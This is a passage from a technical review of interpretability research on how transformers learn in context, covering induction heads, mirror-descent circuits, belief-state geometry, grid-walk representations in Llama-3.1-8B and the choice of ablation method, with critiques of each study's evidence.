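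This is one reason the abstract's claim to offer "a complete mechanistic account" is too strong. The experiments show that induction heads are needed for the task and that the choice of successor depends on earlier heads, but they do not identify what the queries and keys compare. Saanum and colleagues used only zero ablation, and they did not restore a removed context signal or move one between prompts from different contexts. The 3B model also continued to predict above chance without its induction heads, so other components must contribute. The ablations give much better support to the more modest claim in the paper's conclusion, that there is evidence that induction heads learn through an accompanying circuit.

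### Sequences that would separate the explanations

One could separate the explanations by making recent tokens uninformative while keeping the context predictable. The blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a simple way to do this, using two strings that share a middle but begin and end differently, such as A X B and C X D. The prompt contains both strings and then ends with A X, so the right continuation is B. Lengthening X moves the only clue, the opening A, further from the end.

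The post applies the test to a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. With one shared token in the middle, the model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. With four shared tokens, the figures were 0.047 and 0.049, so the preference for B had disappeared. The author located the heads involved by activation patching, replacing the first token of the final string with C. With one shared token, the previous-token head and a head that attends mainly two tokens back both mattered. With two or three, the latter was the most important first-layer head. Its attention reaches about four or five tokens back, which explains why the preference faded with distance.

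The same design would make the ablation of head 13-4 more informative. If the head only supplies one token to a short match, removing it should harm head 14-3's choice only when the distinguishing token lies at the distance that 13-4 covers. If it carries a representation of the whole context, removing it should also harm the choice at longer distances, if 14-3 can make the choice there.

A long enough match could still solve every version of this task. A stricter design would remove all useful overlap between the test string and earlier occurrences of its final token. For example, context A could contain the chunks u v w z and w z x y, and context B the chunks v u z w and z w x t. The prompt would contain all four chunks equally often, in random order, and end with u v x. Every earlier x would follow w z or z w, neither of which matches u v, so token matching would not favor y or t. To favor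 y, a model would have to infer that u v and w z belong to the same context, and that y follows x in that context.

One could then test whether removing the context-matching heads abolishes the preference for y but leaves the prediction of exact repetitions intact. If it does, that would be much stronger evidence that the heads represent contexts. If the model showed no preference for y to begin with, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might still represent contexts but need far more evidence to link two chunks that share only some of their tokens.

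## How can a transformer learn which past tokens matter?

A prompt can also leave unstated how much each past position matters. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's task, introduced in the first section, the next token's distribution is a weighted average of the rows of a fixed transition matrix π for the last m tokens, and the model has to infer each sequence's weights λᵢ. All possible sets of weights are equally likely. The statistician Adrian Raftery proposed this process, called a Mixture of Transition Distributions, in 1985. With a vocabulary of five tokens and four lags (distances back), it has 3 free weights and 20 free transition probabilities, while a general Markov chain that looks four tokens back has 2,500. D'Angelo and Flammarion suggest that language models face a similar trade-off. The models can't memorise the statistics of every long run of tokens, but they can store short-range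 statistics and use the prompt to infer which earlier tokens to apply them to.

### One update by hand

The text doesn't record which lag produced each token, so the model can't just count how often each lag was used. It has to judge which lag was probably responsible. Suppose the possible lags are one and two steps, and π gives an observed token a probability of 0.8 after the token one step back and 0.2 after the token two steps back. If both lags were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the nearer one produced the token is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. D'Angelo and Flammarion call this probability the lag's responsibility.

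The ideal predictor uses the posterior mean of each weight. After n such tokens, this is

(1 + expected number of tokens that lag i produced) / (m + n)

For the nearer lag in the example, it is (1 + 0.8) / (2 + 1) = 0.6. The expected number is hard to compute because it depends on every possible assignment of lags to tokens. With four lags and 60 tokens, there are 4⁶⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁶.

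D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore turn to mirror descent, an optimisation method that suits weights that must stay positive and add up to one. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential and then rescales:

new λᵢ = λᵢ exp(ηGᵢ) / Σₕ λₕ exp(ηGₕ)

Here η is the step size and Gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of the observed tokens rises with λᵢ. Each token adds to Gᵢ its probability under lag i divided by its probability under the current mixture. With equal starting weights, the mixture gives the example token a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the gradients are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. With a step size of 1, the new weights are proportional to e^1.6 (about 4.95) and e^0.4 (about 1.49), which normalize to 0.77 and 0.23.

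This is too confident after a single token, since the ideal weight is 0.6. A step size of 1/3 gives 0.599. More generally, D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step from equal weights, with step size η = 1/(m + 1), matches the posterior mean to first order, provided that the evidence only slightly favours any lag over the others and the log-likelihood is approximately linear.

Taking more steps can make the estimate worse. From 0.77, a second step of size 1 leads to 0.89, and further steps approach 1, which is the maximum-likelihood answer but is based on only one token. The gradient also grows with the number of tokens, so a fixed step size would push the weights to extremes on long sequences. D'Angelo and Flammarion derive a stable step size proportional to 1/T, where T is the sequence length.

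### The same update in three attention layers

They then set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand so that it performs exactly one step. The transformer has one head per layer and no MLP layers, and each layer appends its output to the residual vector instead of adding it.

In the first layer, each token attends to the m tokens before it. The attention score for an earlier token is the logarithm of the probability, under π, that the current token follows it. The softmax exponentiates these scores and scales the results to add up to one, so the resulting attention shares equal the responsibilities. Positional codes then store each lag's share in a separate slot. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), an earlier paper on how transformers select a causal structure from the prompt, uses the same first-layer computation.

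The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence. Because it averages rather than sums, the step size shrinks with sequence length, as the theory requires. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant β and applies another softmax to produce the new weights λ, which appear as the final position's attention weights on the last m tokens. The output matrix, which contains π, converts this weighted mix of tokens into a prediction.

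The equal averaging in the second layer assumes that the weights λ stay constant. If they changed halfway through the sequence, the layer would blend the old and new weights, just as pooled bigram frequencies blend two contexts.

### What the trained models learned

The construction proves that a transformer can do this, but it doesn't prove that a transformer will learn to do it through training. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer models of the same simplified kind, and others with the standard query, key and value matrices, on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. They measured error by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss in nats from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

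Both kinds of trained model had about the same error as the construction at every sequence length. Like the one-step formula, they came close to the ideal predictor on short sequences and fell behind it on long ones. Their attention maps also resembled the construction's. In the simplified models, the learned first-layer matrix was close to π after a softmax. The theory specifically predicts this match, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

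The evidence that the models compute and average responsibilities is stronger than the evidence that they perform mirror descent. Expectation-maximisation, a standard alternative, computes the same averages but uses them directly as the new weights, giving 0.8 instead of 0.77 in the example. The first two layers would look the same under either algorithm. The exponential in the third layer comes from the softmax, which every attention layer has. D'Angelo and Flammarion also tuned the step size separately for each length in both the formula and the construction, which makes a close match in error easier to obtain.

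Their evidence comes from outputs, attention maps and learned weights, not from interventions. Activation patching could test this explanation more directly. Inserting the averaged responsibilities from a sequence with different weights should shift the third layer's attention by the amount the formula predicts.

The training conditions also differ from those of language models. The models minimised squared error at the last token only, because the construction outputs probabilities directly and has a single β for all positions. D'Angelo and Flammarion left models with MLP layers and the usual loss to future work. They also trained five-layer models, whose error was close to that of two mirror-descent steps. They compare only the performance of the two, and on long sequences some runs did better than the two-step formula.

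### Mixing short and long matches

The mirror-descent construction depends on a known π. When the transition probabilities themselves are new in each sequence, a model has to estimate them from matches in the prompt, and long matches are rare. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, by D'Angelo and colleagues, works out what the induction circuit estimates in that case. As described earlier, the circuit gives each earlier token a weight of e^(βn), where n is the number of the k preceding tokens that match the latest k tokens of the prompt. The prediction is

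P(next = j) = total weight of earlier tokens equal to j / total weight of all earlier tokens

For example, with k = 2 and five equally common tokens, about 4% of earlier positions match on both tokens (exact matches), 32% match on one (partial matches) and 64% match on neither. For a 64-token sequence, an approximate formula from the paper gives a best β of about 2.0. Exact matches then get about 43% of the attention and partial matches get 45%, because each partial match gets less attention but there are eight times as many of them. For 1,024 tokens, the best β is about 4.4 and exact matches get 91%. If β were fixed, these shares would not change as the prompt grew, and neither would the error from irrelevant matches.

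Engineers built similar mixtures into language models decades ago. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing combines predictions from matches of each length with weights set in advance. Katz back-off uses the longest match that has occurred and ignores the shorter ones. In the induction circuit, the mixture depends on how many matches of each kind the prompt contains, so the prediction relies on shorter matches when longer ones are missing. Unlike either method, the circuit also counts matches with gaps.

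Many models start every sequence with a special token, which gives the circuit a second way to handle rare matches. A constant amount of attention to this token has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. With a large β and the right constant, the circuit computes the "+1" estimate from the first section, applied to k-token histories.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on chains with k = 2 and five tokens. In one task, the transition probabilities after each two-token history were independent, so a partial match gave no information about the correct row. Trained models without the special token still spread their attention over partial matches, because a blend of unrelated rows crudely substitutes for added constants. In the paper's detailed example of such a model, the first-layer heads already copied the right positions before training, so the example provides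 little evidence that training would discover those positions.

In a second task, histories that shared their latest token had similar transition probabilities. The trained models attended to partial matches even when the special token was present. They performed much better than any version of the added-constant formula, and about as well as a hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers. One of the models was a standard two-layer transformer with learned embeddings, normalisation and MLP layers. Its first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two steps back, and its second layer attended most to full matches and less to partial ones. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the simplified architecture, although the evidence again comes from attention and error rather than ablation.

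### Why graded matching can look like context identification

Token matching can account for much of the adaptive induction heads' preference for the matching context. If the network could also raise β as the prompt grew, that preference would sharpen. Sharpening with prompt length is therefore weak evidence on its own that a head has identified a context.

The formula predicts that the ratio of attention between two earlier positions depends only on which of their k preceding tokens match the latest k tokens of the prompt. An experimenter could use this prediction to separate the two by changing distant text that reveals the context while leaving those tokens alone. If attention then moves from one position to the other, matching over k tokens can't be the whole explanation.

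The mirror-descent circuit gathers its evidence about λ into one vector at the final position, so one could replace the inferred context by patching that vector. The matching circuit has no such vector, and its only information about the context is that some positions match better than others.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Hidden Markov models are a natural place to look for a summary of the past tokens, because the ideal predictor uses one. This summary, called the belief, lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After each token, the predictor updates the belief by Bayes' rule, as in the two-context example, and then applies the transition matrix to get the probabilities for the next state.

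*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a trained transformer's final activations closely resembles the arrangement of ideal beliefs. For the three-state process used in that paper, this arrangement is a fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building the arrangement by moving information between positions.

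In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) asked whether such activations also behave like a small set of discrete states. The current version of the preprint replaces the design and main results of an earlier one. X trained two-layer transformers on three processes, each with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The processes had the same transition matrix but differed in how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state. If all four states are equally likely beforehand, seeing the first symbol raises the probability of state 1 from 0.25 to 0.83 in the easy process, 0.60 in the medium one and 0.35 in the hard one. All 15 models, five per process, came within about 0.02 nats of the ideal loss.

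X grouped the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. In the state-forcing test, X replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster. If the cluster represents a state, the model should now predict the symbols that state emits. The table gives the KL divergence of the model's predictions from that target, so lower is better.

| Version | No replacement | Centre of the right cluster | Centre of a wrong cluster |
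|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the right cluster brings the prediction closer to the target. In the hard version, the right cluster reduces the divergence by 43%, but a wrong cluster reduces it almost as much (last column), so the improvement hardly depends on which state the cluster represents.

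Cluster centres are averages that may never occur in normal use, so X also swapped in real activations from other sequences. In the easy version, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the output by 0.236 nats, while using one from the same cluster changed it by 0.009. The difference was 0.227 nats, compared with 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one.

Comparisons with untrained networks weaken some of the other evidence. A linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs well from trained activations, but about equally well from a network with random weights. A probe that saw only the last four tokens did at least as well as either. X also checked whether movements between clusters followed the true transition matrix. In the easy version, the average divergence from that matrix was 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for untrained ones, a negligible difference.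 Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where the average divergence was 0.221 for trained models and 0.271 for untrained ones.

The forcing test also covers only part of belief tracking. X replaced activations after the layer labelled 1. If layers are numbered from zero, as is common, this is the last layer, so the replacement can affect only the prediction at position 12. In that case, the test shows how the model turns an internal state into a prediction, but not how it infers that state or whether later predictions depend on it.

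A replacement in an earlier layer could test for such dependence. In the easy version, state 1 emits the first symbol with probability 0.78, and the transition matrix gives the same symbol a probability of about 0.56 one step later. After an experimenter forces state 1, a model that carries its belief forward should show both probabilities, while one that computes each prediction afresh from the visible tokens could show only the first.

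## If latent structure can be read from a model, does the model use it?

When Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model with 32 layers, processes a long random walk through a grid of words, its activations come to resemble the grid. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses this grid-like structure to predict the next word or whether the structure is a by-product of simpler copying. The same question arises for any latent context that a probe can decode. For the grid, several groups have tried to answer it by intervening on the model.

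### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, introduced the task, which they call in-context graph tracing. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk starts at one word and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. The prompt lists the words in the order of the walk and never mentions a grid.

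Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to the neighbours of the current word. If "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.8. Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average.

To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 26 over the recent occurrences of each word, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of the 16 words. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. Plotted along the first two directions, the 16 points formed a slightly distorted grid with neighbouring words next to each other. Walks on a hexagonal lattice and random pairs of neighbours from a ring produced the corresponding shapes. When the words were days of the week on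 a scrambled ring, the first two directions still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar activations:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure and that the reorganised activations then allow it to make valid predictions.

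The timing is weak evidence for this, because a by-product of the prediction mechanism could also appear before accuracy rises. Park and colleagues tested whether the model merely copies neighbours from the prompt by comparing its accuracy with that of a predictor that is always right once the current word has occurred before. They estimated this predictor's accuracy as 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ for n words and a prompt of length l, which is already 87% for 25 words and a prompt of 50. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, and it did not match a predictor that needs two earlier occurrences either. This rules out perfect copying after one or two occurrences, but an induction circuit could copy weakly at first and more strongly as examples accumulate.

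### An explanation without a map

Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that such a circuit accounts for both the accuracy and the plot. Every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid next word when "apple" appears again. The grid allows 48 moves, counting both directions, and a walk of 1,400 words contains each of them about 29 times on average, so bigram recall is enough for the task.

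Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads and like previous-token heads on repeated random sequences, then zeroed the top heads on each list. Accuracy on the full prompt fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top four induction heads and to 0.40 without the top 32. Zeroing only the top two previous-token heads lowered accuracy to below 0.60, and zeroing the top 32 lowered it to about 0.30. Zeroing 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85.

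The grid still appeared in the plot after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, and accuracy kept rising with prompt length. When Arditi removed the top 32 previous-token heads instead, the grid lost its shape and accuracy levelled off as prompts got longer.

Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for a word then contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours. To check whether this is enough to produce a grid, Arditi gave each word a random vector eᵢ with 4,096 entries and applied a single round of mixing:

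new vector for word i = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

PCA showed no structure before the mixing and a clear grid after it. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so any similarity after mixing comes from the original vectors that the mixtures share. The cosine similarity of two adjacent words in the centre of the grid rises from about 0 to 0.4, while that of two diagonal words reaches only 0.1. Mixing also nearly doubles any pattern that changes gradually across the grid and cancels any that flips sign from each word to its neighbours, so the gradual patterns dominate the variation that PCA picks out.

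This toy model shows that a grid can appear in a plot even if nothing uses it, but not that Llama's grid arises in the same way. Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy, and that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt even though the grid becomes clear only much later.

The head ablations also don't show whether the model uses the grid. Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy but left the grid intact, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. But the same result would occur if the induction heads took the grid as input, because removing them would leave it intact but unused. Removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the bigram circuit, so this test can't distinguish the effect of losing one from the effect of losing the other.

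A plot or a probe, such as the chunk probe of Saanum and colleagues, shows that information is present in the activations. Only an intervention on that information can test whether the model uses it.

### Removing the map but keeping the heads

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026), a blog post that was not peer reviewed, reports such an intervention on the same model. Ransome ran ten walks on one fixed arrangement of words and took the first two principal components from each. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation among these components. Removing the part of the model's activations in this three-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid neighbour from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas the probability was 89.7% after removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

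This is a more direct test of use than the head ablations, because every head stays in place and only the information it receives changes. The subspace evidently contains something that matters for the predictions, although the model still does far better than chance without it.

The model may use the removed directions to tell words apart rather than to represent the grid. Each grid position belongs to exactly one word, so directions that separate positions also separate words. An induction head has to match the current word with its earlier occurrences, and it will do this less well if the words become harder to tell apart. The average vectors for the 16 words differ along at most 15 independent directions, and Ransome removed roughly the three along which they differ most. The random subspace is a weak comparison because three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than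 0.1% of a vector's squared length. Removing three of the other directions that separate the words would be a fairer test.

Ransome also combined the two kinds of ablation. Zeroing the top 32 "copy heads", which appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads, lowered accuracy to 28%. Removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute. However, Arditi found that removing the top 32 previous-token heads already disrupts the grid. Unless much of the grid survived in Ransome's runs, the further drop probably came from losing other information in the subspace, such as word identity.

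In Arditi's result, the geometry survived ablation of the induction heads, which is the main evidence that the grid does not produce good predictions by itself. The post also misreports this result, saying that the ablation destroyed both performance and geometry.

Park and colleagues had also run a small intervention, which they present as preliminary. They took the activation of the last word in the prompt and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word, which moved it to another place on the grid. On average, the model then gave the new location's neighbours a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.16 without the change and 0.17 with a random vector. Changing three components raised it to 0.65. This result is ambiguous in the same way as Ransome's. The change may have given later layers a new position on a map, or it may have made the current word look like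 a different word, so that the induction heads retrieved the words that had followed that one earlier in the prompt.

*Context Is King* (2026) reports a similar intervention with days of the week in a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some prompts imposed a new order on the days. When the experimenters replaced the activation for one day with that for another, the model named the day that followed the substituted day in the imposed order. Under an ordinary prompt, the same replacement produced the day that follows it in the usual order. The paper concludes that the day's identity, interpreted through the relation in the prompt, causes the answer, but the experiment does not show which geometric direction carries that identity.

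### Questions that copying cannot answer

A map would be more useful for finding the word two steps away, because those two words never appear side by side in the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this in three Gemma models and one OLMo model, after confirming that grid-like and line-like geometry also forms in these models. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response, even if it can be decoded, and "flexibly deployable" if it plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

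In their first experiment, the models still predicted the next word of the walk, but the walk appeared in one of two places. In the first condition, it formed the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued. In the second, it was in the user's message, so formatting tokens separated its last word from the prediction. The models did well in the first condition and poorly in the second, although the geometry was about equally good in both. Bigram recall would produce the same difference, because in the second condition the current token is a formatting token, not the last word of the walk.

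In the second experiment, the prompt contained the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it. The model had to apply the rule to a new case. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

The model may have reached even 40% with little use of the grid. The 4-by-4 version of this rule has only eight valid pairs. Lepori and colleagues showed the model six of them, which used 12 of the 16 words, and the query used a thirteenth. A model that ruled out those 13 words and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time.

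Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are "largely inert". Their conclusion concerns delayed predictions and new tasks in models other than Llama, so it does not conflict with Ransome's claim about immediate predictions. They based it on the models' failures and on measurements of their activations, and did not test it by removing or altering the geometry.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) intervened and found that a model's use of latent structure can change while the structure remains equally decodable. They gave three Qwen3 models a similar two-step task, preceded by up to 32 solved demonstrations. Each demonstration had its own walk on a grid of the same shape, but with the words in different places. The models answered more accurately with demonstrations, but a linear probe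 identified neighbouring words about equally well with or without them, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

They then erased the directions the probe relied on, retraining the probe and repeating the erasure to catch information left elsewhere. As a comparison, they changed the activations by the same amount in an unrelated subspace of the same dimension. Erasing the graph directions lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the comparison did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without.

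The matched size makes this a stronger control than Ransome's random subspace, but it still does not separate the grid from word identity, which may also matter more once a model starts to solve the task. Matsutani and colleagues note that their comparison does not cover removing other task-relevant information, and that some of the improvement may come from shortcuts such as ruling out words already used. The experiment still shows why decodability is a poor measure of use, because a probe would have given nearly the same score in both conditions.

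### Separating a map from remembered steps

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B combines inference about the graph with copying. They used prompts made of walks on a 16-word grid or a 16-word ring, and patched the activation at the last position from one kind of prompt into the other. Both prompts ended at the same word. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full transfer of the preference for one graph's neighbours), the effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30.

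The second figure provides little evidence about how the model reached its prediction. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last position already contains most of that prediction, so copying it should transfer the preference whatever mechanism produced it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that late patches shifted the model's preference toward steps that had never occurred in the receiving prompt, which they take as evidence against the model simply replaying observed transitions. But the patched activation came from a walk of 1,400 words on the other graph, where those steps had almost certainly occurred many times, so an induction circuit could have retrieved them there before the patch.

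Their steering experiment is more specific. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many prompts, multiplied it by five, and added it to activations from new ring prompts. This moved the preference 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with about 2% for a random vector of equal length and almost nothing for a vector computed from shuffled labels. The averaged vector therefore influences the prediction, but the experiment does not establish whether it represents the shape of a graph or a summary of the steps retrieved so far.

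A more decisive test would omit one connection from the walk. Suppose "apple" and "sand" are adjacent on the grid, but the walk never moves between them. Their other neighbours still show where both belong. If the model uses a map of the grid, it should give "sand" a higher probability after "apple" than it gives an unrelated word, whereas bigram recall would give both words the same probability.

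On a fixed grid, every earlier successor stays valid, unlike in Saanum and colleagues' chunk sequences. Arditi's account of the grid therefore does not explain how adaptive induction heads choose among successors. Arditi suggests studying tasks whose structure depends on context.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues came close to such a test with prompts that mixed 100-word stretches of the grid and ring walks over the same 16 words, so that the valid successors depended on the current stretch. They found both shapes in the activations, in separate subspaces, but they intervened only on prompts drawn from a single graph. One could instead patch an early-layer activation from a grid stretch into a ring stretch of the same prompt, at places where the last few words are identical. If the model then favoured the grid's successors, its prediction would depend on information about the context beyond those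 words.

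## What should replace the activity of an ablated component?

Saanum and colleagues, Arditi, and Ransome all ablated attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Later layers still process those zeros like any other input, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The damage after an ablation can therefore come from the replacement value as well as from the loss of the head's information.

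### Four replacements

Li and Janson (2024) compare the usual replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let a(x) be a head's output on prompt x, and let M(x, v) be the model's prediction when v replaces that output. The table uses x′ for a second prompt, drawn independently of x, and E for an average over prompts. The loss L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's prediction, M(x).

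| Ablation | Replacement v | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model do if the head adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | E[a(x′)] | How well does it do if the head writes its average output on every prompt? |
| Resample | a(x′) | How well does it do if the head's output belongs to another prompt? |
| Optimal | the constant c that minimises E[L(M(x, c), M(x))] | How well could the rest of the model do without any information from the head? |

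None of these replacements contains information about the current prompt. The optimal constant has no general formula, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

The name of an ablation method does not always describe the replacement reliably. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) "mean-ablates" a head by making it attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones. The head's output is then an average over the current prompt's tokens, so it still depends on the prompt.

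Researchers also use "ablation" for removing a part before training. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to classify a point after a set of labelled examples. On one task, the normal version reached 78.3% accuracy, a version without positional encodings reached 78.2%, and a version whose query and key weights stayed frozen during training reached 49.6%, no better than guessing. These results show what training can achieve without a part, but not whether the normal model uses that part. Removing the positional encodings from the normal model after training might still have lowered its accuracy, because its other weights were trained with them in place.

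### A worked example

Suppose a head outputs 5 in context A and 3 in context B, and the two contexts are equally common. A later unit subtracts 4 and uses the result as the logit for A's answer over B's. The logit is then +1 in A and −1 in B, so the intact model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.73 in both contexts.

| Ablation | Value the later unit receives | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
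|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in A, 3 in B | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Zero | 0 | 4.018 | 0.018 | 2.018 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Resample | 5 or 3 at random | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.813 |

The optimal constant here is also 4, by symmetry.

After mean ablation, the logit is 0 and the model gives both answers a probability of one half, which is the best it can do without information about the context. Losing the context therefore raises the loss by 0.693 − 0.313 = 0.380 nats. Zero ablation raises it by 1.705 nats, more than four times as much, because the later unit still subtracts 4 and the logit becomes −4 in both contexts. The model then gives a high probability to the wrong answer in A, and a higher probability than before to the right answer in B.

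Accuracy does not show this difference, because with a threshold at zero it is 50% after zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling. After zero ablation, the model always chooses B's answer, which is right half the time. After mean ablation, the two answers tie, so the model can only guess.

We can write a head's output as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the prompt. In the example, μ is 4 and δ(x) is +1 or −1. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation also removes μ. Training adjusts the later layers to μ as well as to δ(x), so they may work badly without μ even if it carries no information.

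### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. The average damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage each of its possible values would do as a constant, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term. Any damage beyond what the optimal constant does must therefore come from spoofing. By this reasoning, spoofing causes 1.325 of the 1.705 nats of damage in the example.

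They measured this effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that occurs only once. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. In this task, most of the damage from the three standard methods therefore came from the replacement values.

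Optimal ablation results still need careful interpretation when one context is more common than the other. If 80% of the prompts in the example came from context A, the constant that minimised the loss on the correct answers would be about 5.39, which is more than the head ever writes. With this constant, the model would give answer A a probability of 0.8 on every prompt and be right 80% of the time with no information about the context. Mean ablation would use 4.6 and give the same accuracy. Tests of context-carrying heads are easier to interpret when the contexts are equally common.

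### Activations outside the usual range

Replacing many components at once makes a model more likely to produce activations that differ from those in normal use, which are often called off-distribution. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by replacing between 71% and 95% of a model's connections. Replacing them with zeros reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in models with 410 million parameters or more, while replacing them with means gave accuracies from 14% to 68% across the models.

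The choice of replacement also affected one of that paper's comparisons. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them, a statistically significant difference in every model. The difference disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation of the circuits.

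A mean activation can also be off-distribution. If a head represents four equally common contexts by perpendicular vectors of length 1, their mean has a length of 0.5 and matches none of them. Resampling avoids this because every replacement is an output the head actually produced. But that output may contradict what other heads have written about the current prompt.

The mean also depends on which prompts the experimenter averages over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses averages over natural text. These also remove whatever the head writes on every prompt of a particular task, which averages over that task's prompts would keep.

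Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use a more selective average. For each token in an arithmetic prompt, they replace the activation with its mean over other prompts that have the same token at the same position:

replacement at position t = E[activation at t | token at t]

This replacement keeps what the model computes from the token itself and from the general form of the task, but removes information about the other numbers. On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B stayed accurate when the researchers applied it to the first 15 layers, but accuracy collapsed when they applied it to the first 16. Simpler ways of blocking the same information, such as letting each token attend only to itself, damaged the model after far fewer layers. The researchers think those methods produced off-distribution activations. If they had used only a cruder replacement, they might have concluded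 that the early layers need to exchange information between tokens.

### When zero is a reasonable choice

A good average requires comparable prompts, which are sometimes hard to find. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) defend zero ablation on these grounds in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of heads that become important when a model is trained to reason at length about mathematics. Their prompts differ in length and subject, and the same position may fall at different stages of a solution, so an average over prompts has no clear meaning.

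In a pilot, the researchers tried mean ablation on two sets of five heads, one linked to reasoning and one from the base model. Ablating either set lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They therefore used zero ablation, which switches a group of heads off completely, as a deliberately aggressive test. They interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in that sense, not as a precise measure of their contribution.

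This defence is fair if the question is about complete removal. The pilot is a weaker argument, since two groups of heads may have similar effects because they are about equally important. The results also show the limits of complete removal. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a set of heads identified on trivia questions reduced the scores on all four mathematics and science benchmarks to zero, while zeroing the reasoning heads lowered them only moderately. This does not show that the trivia heads do the reasoning, because they may supply something that every task needs, which could include a constant.

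### Six choices in testing a circuit

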